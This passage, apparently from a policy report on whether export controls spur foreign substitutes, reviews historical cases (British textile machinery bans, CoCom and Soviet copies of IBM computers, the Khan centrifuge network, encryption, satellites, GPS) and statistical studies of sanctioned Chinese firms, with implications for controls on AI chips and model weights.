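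It is harder to say how far the ban delayed other countries. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, reports that France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies in 1790, compared with 18,000 in Britain, and partly blames the ban. The French obtained blueprints and some English and Irish engineers, but they lacked wide access to the skills that workers learn only by using the machines. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, an essay by the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), cites an estimate that French output per worker in cotton spinning was only 40 percent of the British level in the late 1850s, about the same as Britain's output per worker in 1830.

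That is a lag of nearly thirty years, and it came long after the ban had ended. Pseudoerasmus doubts that the ban explains much of it. New England faced the same ban and still adopted ring spinning and fully automatic looms well before Lancashire did, which is hard to explain if the ban caused much of the French lag. France also kept British cloth out until 1860, which may have allowed its mills to stay inefficient.

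French cotton is also an early example of a country building a domestic substitute after losing access to a better foreign product. Napoleon's blockade of British goods was not meant to help the cotton industry, but it made British yarn much harder to get in northern France than in the south. Juhász found that the regions that lost the most access added the most spinning capacity and then kept their lead. Each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three extra spindles in 1840. France ended up with a large cotton industry that could not match Britain's prices.

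Jeremy concludes in *Damming the Flood* (1977) that the British policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. By the 1840s it was also of little value. Gladstone estimated that legal access to British machines would save foreigners 5 to 10 percent of their price, after carriage and import duty. Machinery accounted for at most 5 percent of the value of the finished goods, so repeal would cut foreigners' costs by between 0.25 and 0.5 percent.

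Opponents had two good replies. One member argued that the government could have enforced the law by making manufacturers register every machine they built. Tennent, who wanted an inquiry and had not made up his mind, pointed out that foreigners would not pay premiums of 50 to 75 percent for British machines unless the machines gave them an advantage. Even Gladstone conceded that the early bans had seemed for a time to preserve a British monopoly. The policy probably did more good in the eighteenth century, when few people outside Britain could build or repair the machines, than in its last two decades, when British mechanics were free to move abroad and teach those skills.

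### CoCom and the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal body in Paris through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan agreed on what not to sell to communist countries. It had no treaty, members decided unanimously, and each enforced the common lists under its own laws. The lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, including computers, machine tools, encryption and satellites.

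Western governments learned a good deal about the leaks from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he handed over some 4,000 documents about the Soviet effort to collect Western technology. They described a system much like a purchasing department. Defence industries submitted lists of what they needed, a state commission approved and funded the requests, and intelligence officers and trade officials tried to fill them, often through front companies. A 1985 US government report on the system cited a Soviet estimate that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved Soviet designers about five years of work. That estimate suggests that whatever secrecy still held was also valuable.

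The most notorious diversion involved companies in two allied countries, Japan and Norway. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, shipped four computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The machines could shape large propellers by moving along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler machines that CoCom allowed. An employee of a trading company that helped arrange the sale reported it in 1985, and in 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

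A smoother propeller makes less noise, and American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. The machines may well have helped, but Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviets, had also told them how easily the US Navy could hear their submarines. Norwegian investigators found that companies in other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union similar machines earlier. The case is therefore good evidence that a determined buyer could get a controlled item, but much weaker evidence of how much difference the item made.

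Soviet computing was a far larger effort. In 1964 the American company IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet planners decided to copy it. The CIA dated the final decision to 1969, when the Soviet Union and five Eastern European allies set up a joint commission for the project, known as Ryad. Time magazine reported that KGB agents had apparently smuggled a System/360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s, and TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing* says that plans and pieces of hardware also arrived in secret. The first Ryad machines came out in 1972. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of the period, the planners hoped to have 35,000 running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980.

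Many people who worked in Soviet computing came to believe that this decision ensured they would stay behind. McVey's *Computing in Russia* describes veterans who remembered it as a betrayal. Their argument has some force, because copying cannot start until the original is on sale. By the time the first Ryad machines appeared, IBM had already announced its next family, the System/370. Engineers who spend their careers working out the reasons for other people's design choices also get less practice making their own.

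But the planners had reasons to adopt IBM's design. The best Soviet computer of the 1960s, the BESM-6, came close to Western machines in performance, but it was not designed for mass production, and different Soviet models could not share programs. Adopting IBM's design let the Soviet bloc use a huge library of Western software. According to a participant's history on computer-museum.ru, researchers at the Soviet Academy of Sciences also found that programs for the IBM machine needed only a third to two-thirds as much memory as comparable Soviet programs.

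Soviet factories were a larger problem than the decision to copy IBM. Scanalyst's *RYAD*, a forum post, calls that decision a tremendous blow to Soviet designers, but it also says that their electronic components were years behind IBM's when they started. An original design would have had to use the same components. Soviet engineers did continue an original line, the Elbrus computers, mainly for military use, and poor components held it back too. *Time* blamed bureaucracy and the lack of competition in the Soviet Union, when more than a hundred American companies were making computers.

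Japan's experience is the best reason to doubt that copying was the main cause of the Soviet lag in computing. Fujitsu and Hitachi also built large computers in the 1970s that ran IBM software, and by the early 1980s their machines rivalled IBM's in speed. They had good domestic chips, fierce competitors and legal access to American partners, all of which the Soviet Union lacked. Copying probably set the Soviet Union back a few years with each generation of machines, but an economy that could make good components in quantity might still have overtaken IBM, as the Japanese firms at times did.

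CoCom contributed to the component gap by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment, but how much is unclear because central planning would have held the industry back anyway. The embargo was also not the only reason the planners copied. A ready-made software library would have attracted them even if IBM had been free to sell them computers, and RCA, an American company that faced no embargo, had built machines compatible with the System/360 in the 1960s. Counting every Ryad computer as a response to the embargo would therefore exaggerate how much substitution offset it.

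### Uranium centrifuges and the Khan network

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Each machine enriches it very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands into cascades.

Centrifuges made it possible to build much smaller enrichment plants. The plant that the United States built at Oak Ridge during the Second World War used an older method, covered 44 acres and employed some 12,000 people at its peak. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist who had advised the State Department, estimated in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant for one bomb a year. By his estimate,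 the plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

American controls go back to 1954, when the US government stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015). Those machines would have taken many years to produce enough material for a bomb. The better design came from the Soviet Union, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had worked on centrifuges as a captive. After he was freed in 1956, American intelligence agents persuaded him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). He also worked with a German firm. In 1960 the US government tried to make the technology secret again, but foreigners had made the key advances abroad, so the new secrecy mostly hampered Americans,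 according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012).

One employee then took the technology to Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms, often legally, because export rules covered complete centrifuges better than valves, tubes and power supplies.

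From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold the same package to others. Their network had middlemen in Dubai and a workshop in Malaysia, and it supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. It was a grey market, in which a factory might lawfully make a part without knowing who would use it. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship bound for Libya searched and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

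Kemp thinks that focusing on such networks misses the larger problem. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen of them had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The technology has not changed in half a century while ordinary industrial skill has spread, so controls that worked in the 1950s were no longer a real constraint by the 1980s. He concludes that governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

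Very few states have gone from centrifuges to bombs. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and only Pakistan relied on centrifuges for its first ones. Khan's customers also found the technology difficult. Iran bought its first designs and parts in 1987 but did not run a full cascade at its Natanz plant until 2006. Libya paid for an entire plant and never operated one. North Korea succeeded, and showed American visitors a working plant in 2010.

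An early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission suggests how both sides could be right. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the contractor Union Carbide found that even a fairly undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. On this view, controls can slow a determined state but not stop it. The large sums states paid Khan also suggest that they did not think they could easily do without him. Kemp could answer that they chose badly, since the designs Khan sold were harder to make than the simple machine Kemp has in mind.

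It is difficult to settle the matter by counting countries. Most governments that could have built a bomb never seriously tried, and their restraint supports Kemp's emphasis on motives as much as it supports the success of controls. Iran's nineteen years include political hesitation and technical mistakes as well as trouble buying parts. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a sympathetic commentary, says that the question has divided American experts since 1945 and that Kemp's article is unlikely to resolve it.

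### Getting the machine and matching the industry

The delays in these cases ran from several years to two decades, and none of them measures the effect of a control alone:

| Technology | Starting point | Working equivalent | Gap | Other causes of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water frame | Arkwright's patent, 1769 | Slater's mill in the United States, 1790 | 21 years | War |
| System/360 | IBM's announcement, 1964 | First Ryad computers, 1972 | 8 years | Poor components, central planning |
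| Centrifuge | Iran's first purchase, 1987 | Full cascade at Natanz, 2006 | 19 years | Political hesitation, technical mistakes |

A first working copy was also far from a competitive industry. Philadelphia had a spinning mule that nobody could assemble. A Hamburg machine works in 1840 imported its director, workers, tools, iron and even coal from England at great expense. The Soviet Union had IBM's design but lacked the company's components. In each case, the people who obtained the item still lacked skills, suppliers or experience that smugglers could not ship, and they usually needed years to develop them.

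How much this matters depends on what the recipient wants. A cotton mill or a computer maker has to keep its costs near those of its rivals, so a ban that leaves it with older, more expensive machines continues to hurt even when the machines get through. A state that wants a bomb does not have to compete with Urenco on price. It can use a decades-old design in a plant that no commercial firm would run, and still get the bomb. Controls on AI face both kinds of buyer. A company that hopes to serve millions of customers is closer to the cotton mill, while an army that needs one sufficiently capable model is closer to the state that wants a bomb.

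## Historical controls on encryption, satellites and navigation signals

Foreign alternatives to American encryption software, commercial satellites and the GPS navigation signal grew while the United States restricted its own products. People who argue that export controls create competitors usually cite these three cases. But the original studies contain much less evidence about what caused this growth than later accounts suggest, and some of the most quoted figures do not match those in the studies.

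### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A 128-bit key has far too many for any computer to search.

Before 1996 the US munitions list covered encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan for "recovery" features, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. American companies often made two versions of a product. Netscape's web browser, for example, used 128-bit keys in the US and 40-bit keys abroad.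 In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version in eight days.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite U.S. export controls because software is easy to copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon circulated abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code in a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program. Two Australians wrote a free encryption library that grew into OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. American programmers had to be careful about joining such projects, and Hecker (2000) explained what the rules allowed in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*.

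Critics of the controls most often cite a count of 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. The count comes from a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), who judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. Wolfe (1998) had already made much the same case in a Cato Institute paper, *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*.

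The survey is good evidence that foreign encryption products were available, but weak evidence that the controls led to their development. It counted products, not sales or users. At least 167 of the 805 foreign products used methods stronger than the 56-bit standard, so only about a fifth clearly offered something that American exporters could not. The United States had 963 products in the 1997 count, more than all other countries combined. Most of the new foreign products were for communications, and the growth of the internet would have created demand for those under any export policy. Some of the increase may also reflect better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the researchers came across a single company. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

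Hoffman and colleagues also describe companies that clearly benefited from the controls. The German firm Brokat entered internet banking by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European market. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that passed traffic from 40-bit browsers through 128-bit encryption. Its customers could keep their American browsers, so Netscape and Microsoft did not necessarily lose customers to foreign encryption products.

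A joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that customers could not tell how strong a product's encryption was and sometimes chose foreign products because of their labels.

The US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining requirements as a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for selling strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Brokat became insolvent in 2001, probably more because of the dot-com crash than the new rules.

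For most of the decade, then, the controls kept strong encryption out of the software that most people abroad used by default, but anyone determined to have it could still get it. The 1996 study suggested that the controls may also have discouraged American companies from building better security into ordinary products. An intelligence agency trying to read as much foreign traffic as possible might call these effects a success, though the NSA has not published what it learned as a result. But the foreign governments and criminals whose messages it most wanted to read had the strongest reasons to install stronger encryption.

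Weak encryption also outlasted the policy, because many web servers went on supporting the old export-grade methods for compatibility. In 2015 researchers demonstrated two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that made modern browsers and servers use those methods, exposing Americans as much as anyone else.

### Commercial satellites, 1999–2014

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. The same year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, reviewed the Chinese investigation, and the Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the real fault. Congress responded by putting all satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from March 1999, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations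 (ITAR).

The United States was the only space-faring country that treated all commercial satellites as munitions, according to the *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (Departments of Defense and State, 2012). It also claimed control over the re-export of foreign satellites that contained American parts. A European manufacturer that wanted to launch on a cheap Chinese rocket therefore had a reason to avoid even minor American components.

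American manufacturers then lost market share, but estimates of the loss vary enormously. AIA's *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, a press release from the aerospace industry's trade association, put the fall at 73 percent to 27 percent. The Space Review gave the average share before 1999 as 83 percent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the main official study, has three measures, and none of them fell nearly as far as the trade association's:

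| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator. The second row also includes the Iridium and Globalstar networks, large groups of mostly American-made satellites launched into low orbits in the late 1990s. The American share would have fallen once those networks were complete, whatever the export rules. Without the low-orbit satellites, it fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19. Six of those 10 points were lost by 1999–2001, when some of the satellites being launched had been ordered before the rules changed.

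The companies told the government that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, mainly because licences took so long. The State Department denied fewer than 1 percent of applications. The companies' foreign sales in those years came to about $13.6 billion, so by their own account they lost roughly 15 percent of what they would otherwise have sold abroad.

That is a substantial loss, but it is too small to explain the fall in market share. If American manufacturers had kept 63 percent of world satellite revenue after 2001, they would have earned about $6.4 billion a year instead of $4.2 billion. The reported losses averaged $588 million a year across all space products. Even if all of that had been for satellites, it would account for only about a quarter of the $2.2 billion gap. The true share could be higher, since companies may never hear about customers who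 ruled them out from the start, or lower, since the companies wanted looser rules, knew who was collecting the figures, and so had reason to overstate their losses.

The same companies attributed foreign competitors' strength to other causes as well. Their most common write-in answer on the survey was European preference for European products. They cited cost for 37 percent of the competing products and subsidies for 21 percent.

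In a later, larger survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), respondents estimated that they had lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales because of export controls from 2009 to 2012. Nelson (2014), a Commerce Department analyst, reported foreign sales of about $22 billion for the same years, so the loss was between 4 and 8 percent of potential foreign sales. Export controls were not among the respondents' ten main worries overall, though only about a quarter of them exported under the controls. But 128 respondents said that the controls had helped to create foreign competitors. One thought that without ITAR the European space industry would not have grown "so significantly, so quickly".

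Some European substitution was clearly a response to the rules. The designers of one star tracker, which works out a satellite's orientation from the stars, replaced its American components with French ones to make it "ITAR-free", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, sold the best-known ITAR-free product, a version of its Spacebus 4000 satellite marketed as free of restricted American parts. Chinese rockets launched several. In August 2013 the company dropped the label. The company said American suppliers had been misclassifying controlled parts since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. One supplier, Aeroflex, accepted an $8 million fine. It had shipped 100 custom radiation-resistant chips to France between 2001 and 2003 for satellites later launched from China, according to SpaceNews.

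The most famous example of substitution was partly diversion. For more than a decade, a leading European manufacturer sold a satellite as free of American parts when it still contained some. The product line ended after the State Department investigated. This counts against the claim that ITAR quickly produced a full replacement for American technology, but it also means that China had been getting some of that technology all along.

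By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State had concluded that munitions controls on ordinary communications satellites had no noticeable benefit for national security, because comparable satellites were available elsewhere. They added that when foreign customers stop buying American parts, the United States knows less about what those customers are building. They proposed moving ordinary satellites to the Commerce Department's list rather than dropping controls altogether, because even these satellites could give a less experienced country basic military communications or a way to jam signals. Congress allowed the move, which took effect in 2014, but kept the ban on exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism (Wolf 2014, *Space Export Controls Update*).

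The law behind the move, which Congress had passed in 1998, was meant to keep China from improving its rockets and satellites with American help. The 2007 and 2014 surveys measured what the rules cost American companies, but neither estimated how much the rules slowed China down. Without that estimate, nobody can calculate an offset for the satellite controls, even if the sales figures are reliable.

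### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and anyone with a receiver can use its signal for free. The United States restricted the signal's quality instead of its export. Until May 2000, it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability, which could make a position wrong by up to 100 metres. It could also have cut off the civilian signal in a crisis.

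European agencies had studied a navigation system of their own since the 1980s, according to Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*. The European Commission formally proposed one in *Galileo* (1999), arguing that Europe's safety would otherwise depend on a system outside its control, that the owner of a near-monopoly might start charging, and that European companies could miss out on a market that might reach €40 billion by 2005. GPS also worked poorly in cities and in the far north.

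Leaders and officials weighed these motives differently. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned in 2001 that without Galileo the European Union would become an "industrial and economic vassal" of the United States. Aviation Today (2002), which quoted him, suggested that economics might matter more than politics. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason and compares the decision to the earlier ones to build Ariane rockets and Airbus aircraft. The Airbus case shows that European governments sometimes pay for an alternative when nobody has threatened to cut off their supply, since Boeing was willing to sell airliners to Europe.

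The end of selective availability is a partial test of these motives. Larsen (2000), in *Legal Issues Relating to Civilian and Military Dual Uses of GNSS*, noted that civilians now got the same quality of service as the military. European ministers still approved Galileo in 2002, which suggests that poor accuracy was not Europe's main complaint. Industrial ambition could explain the decision, and so could fear of a shut-off, since the United States could still switch off the signal. SpaceNews reported that this fear had driven the project politically from the start, and that American officials had "gone hoarse" explaining that civilians shared in overseeing GPS. Their assurances fell short of the binding commitments that Clayton and colleagues recommend to dominant countries.

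The European Commission had first explored a cheaper joint system with the United States, on condition that Europe got firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in control. The United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. Europe's own system, Galileo, which the Commission had estimated would cost €2.2 to €2.9 billion, was slow to develop. It began its first services in December 2016, well over budget. Woodward and Rogoyski now advise smaller states to take much the same two steps with AI, by negotiating guaranteed access to American models and pooling their own capabilities regionally.

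China began work on the first, regional stage of its BeiDou navigation system in 1994, two years before the missile tests near Taiwan that are popularly said to have prompted it. In the popular account, the United States disrupted GPS during the tests and two missiles went astray. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* quotes a retired senior officer who said that a failure during the tests had prompted China to build its own system. The South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?* says only that disruption "is thought to be" the reason the missiles went astray. The incident may well have made the project larger and more urgent, but it cannot have started it. An army preparing for a possible war with the United States would hardly want to rely on an American signal in any case.

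Galileo and BeiDou compete with GPS, and they weakened American leverage because a country with another signal has less to fear from losing GPS. But the United States lost no sales to them, because it provides the GPS signal for free. Most new phones use several systems at once, which makes positioning more reliable for Americans too.

### How the three cases differ

| | Encryption | Commercial satellites | Satellite navigation |
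|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Almost free once someone publishes the code | Hard: a handful of companies could build large ones | Very hard: billions of euros and well over a decade |
| Foreign availability at the start | High | Considerable, mainly in Europe | Low: only Russia's GLONASS |
| Controlling states | All major producers to some extent, the United States most strictly | The United States alone treated them all as munitions | The United States alone controlled GPS |

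Alternatives seem to have appeared faster when the technology was easier to copy. PGP crossed borders within days, while Galileo took 17 years from proposal to service. Whether the United States lost business depended more on the availability of foreign products. European companies were already building large satellites in 1999, so customers who disliked ITAR could buy from them immediately. Many foreign governments formally controlled encryption, but their rules did not stop Brokat from selling 128-bit products across Europe.

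AI chips are at least as hard to copy as satellites, and foreign alternatives were less available in 2022 than they were for satellites in 1999. The Netherlands and Japan also help restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Substitution should therefore be slower for chips than it was for satellites. Published model weights are much more like PGP, the encryption software that spread abroad despite US export controls.

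### Why failures are easier to remember

These cases are famous partly because the controls caused trouble. When a control works by stopping someone from ordering a product or building a weapon, there is little to report.

Selective coverage can make controls look much less effective than they were. Suppose governments impose 20 controls, and 12 work and 8 fail. If historians and journalists write about three-quarters of the failures but only a quarter of the successes, the published record will contain six failures and three successes. A careful reader would conclude that two-thirds of controls fail, when the true figure is 40 percent.

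The people who collect the evidence add to this bias. Exporters know what a licence costs them and have an incentive to report it. The 2014 survey asked American organisations which of eight harmful effects they had suffered. A matching survey of Chinese satellite makers, asking what they had been unable to buy, would be at least as useful but much harder to run. The Bureau of Industry and Security had reviewed 27 earlier studies of the space industry and found some very narrow and others reliant on anecdotes. Debates over repeal also produce many recorded complaints, as the British one did in the 1840s, while a control that stays in force may never be properly examined.

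Secrecy can hide failures as well as successes. A government that discovers a successful smuggling route may keep quiet to watch it, and Western governments knew little about the scale of Soviet collection until Vetrov handed over his documents. The record is probably biased towards famous failures, but nobody knows by how much.

A fairer sample would come from the control lists rather than history books. A researcher could take every item the United States added between, say, 1980 and 2000, and draw cases at random before looking at how they turned out. The sample should include dull items and the multilateral lists for nuclear, chemical and missile technology. The Departments of Defense and State credit those multilateral arrangements with making many American controls more effective, yet people arguing about chips seldom mention them.

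For each case, a study would need to establish what the target could obtain after five and ten years, in what quantity, at what price and how far behind the leaders. Figures on the seller's losses don't show this. The study would also need a comparison, such as a similar uncontrolled product, because foreign encryption and European satellites were both growing before the events that supposedly created them. Finally, it would need evidence that the target wanted the item, since otherwise a ban on something nobody tried to buy would look like a perfect success.

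Sorting the cases into successes and failures would still hide how a control's usefulness changes over time. Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery was probably useful in 1780 and nearly worthless by 1840, so its group would depend on the year chosen. It would be better to record how long each control remained effective, and to count those still in force as unfinished.

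## Statistical studies of firms, inventions and trade flows

The historical cases lack comparison groups, so it is hard to separate the effect of a control from other causes of change. Economists try to find two groups of firms or products that developed alike until one lost access to something, and then compare how much each changed. If affected firms go from 10 patents a year to 16 while similar unaffected firms go from 10 to 13, the estimated effect of the control is three extra patents a year, not six. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the control. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the control, but not whether they would have continued to.

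### Cotton and rare earths

Some of the clearest evidence that a shortage redirects invention comes from the American Civil War. In 1860 British mills bought 77 percent of their cotton from the United States and 17 percent from India. When the Union navy blockaded Southern ports in 1861, the mills had to use much more Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres. Existing machines struggled to remove its seeds without damaging the cotton.

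*Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014) sorts British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 kinds of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre. Three kinds dealt with the problems of Indian cotton: gins that remove seeds, machines that open and beat compressed fibres, and carding devices that remove dirt. During the American Civil War, patents for these three roughly tripled relative to the other 19. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 1.8 to 5.3 times. That interval may be too narrow because only three groups were affected, but in a much more cautious test, chance alone would still produce a result this large less than 5 percent of the time.

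Valuable patents increased too. Inventors had to pay a fee after three years to keep a patent in force, and fewer than a fifth did. Renewed patents for the three kinds of machinery rose at least as much as the total, although that estimate is less certain. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, then returned to its pre-war level even though Indian cotton was much more plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but those crops were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices stayed low. This pattern fits the market size effect in Acemoglu's theory.

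The new machines did not make Indian cotton as good as American cotton. By Hanlon's rough calculation, mills lost 22 percent of the weight of Indian cotton as waste in 1862 and between 15.5 and 17.9 percent by 1866–68. For other cotton the loss stayed near 10 percent. British output fell by as much as half during the war, and by the late 1870s India's share of British cotton imports was back at its pre-war level. The mills also had an advantage that buyers of banned technology may lack. India could already ship its cotton in quantity, so inventors only had to adapt machines to it.

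A more recent case is China's 2010 cut to its export quotas for rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. China mined nearly all of the world's supply at the time. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Laura Alfaro and three co-authors, who found that the cuts led to new supplies and to more innovation worldwide in industries that depend on rare earths. Yet foreign manufacturers still depended on China fifteen years later. It refined about 90 percent of the world's rare earths in 2025, when it imposed new restrictions that again alarmed those manufacturers.

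### Chinese importers after 2007

Liu and colleagues mainly study an American control that looks more like the chip rules. In June 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they would serve a military purpose in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them before the final version. The researchers could therefore compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Their data cover about 10,400 firms up to 2013.

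In an average year before 2007, 27 percent of the firms imported controlled goods from the United States. The rule lowered that share by 18 percentage points among affected firms. The share that imported them from any foreign country fell by 10 points, from 53 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fully replace American ones.

Affected firms also increased their spending on research and development (R&D) by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent, relative to the comparison group. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about 23 to 80 percent for spending and 23 to 60 percent for patent applications.

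These percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. The share of firms that applied for any patent in a given year rose by 2.8 percentage points, from 12 percent. About two-thirds of firms reported no R&D spending in a typical year. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage change can depend on the unit of currency, which makes it unreliable. The spending result is also weaker than the patent result. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, patents still rose significantly but R&D spending did not.

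The dropped products make a good but imperfect comparison group. Officials tended to keep controls on the goods with the most military use and those that China could not easily buy elsewhere. The Chinese government was expanding its armed forces and might have put more money into those technologies even without the controls. The two groups of firms had similar trends in research and patenting before 2007, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

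Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded even more strongly in percentage terms. Their patents in the restricted technologies rose by 361 percent, from about 0.02 per firm per year to 0.09. The study's method could exaggerate this effect, because it identifies suppliers from tax invoices that link them to their customers, and these begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that developed a good replacement in 2010 and won customers with it would appear in the data as an existing supplier, while one that tried and failed might not appear.

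Liu and colleagues did not measure how many of the missing products Chinese firms eventually made, or how good they were, so their results do not show how much of the loss Chinese production offset. Sales at affected firms fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group. By 2013, the extra research does not seem to have left these firms better off than before.

### Blacklisted Chinese firms

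Most research on recent controls concerns the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations. American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on it, and officials usually review applications with a presumption of denial.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), written for the World Bank, compared blacklisted firms with others in the same sector that had similar patent records. Two studies used companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared blacklisted companies with the rest, while *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) first matched the two groups on productivity, capital, state ownership and subsidies. The newest and broadest study is by researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research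 centres for the US government. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) drew its comparison group from about 115,000 public and private companies.

| Study | Blacklisted firms covered | Change after blacklisting |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Patenting firms added in 2013–2019 | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded firms, 2013–2022 data | R&D up relative to company size, patents little changed |
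| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded firms added in 2018–2022 | No significant change in R&D spending, assets −6%, subsidies +23% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms, 2012–2024 data | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36% |

Some of the disagreement about R&D probably arises because several studies measure it as a share of a company's assets. If a company spends 6 million on R&D and has assets of 100 million, the ratio is 6 percent. If its assets shrink to 94 million and its R&D spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 6.4 percent. Hayakawa and Yang think this may explain the increases others found. The published version of their paper, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

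Selection could explain more of the increase in R&D. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be listed, and such companies might have raised their R&D faster than others anyway. Huawei's R&D spending, for example, was growing well before the United States blacklisted it in 2019. It rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, and then to 161.5 billion in 2022. Anyone who looked only at the years after 2019 would attribute all the later growth to the blacklist.

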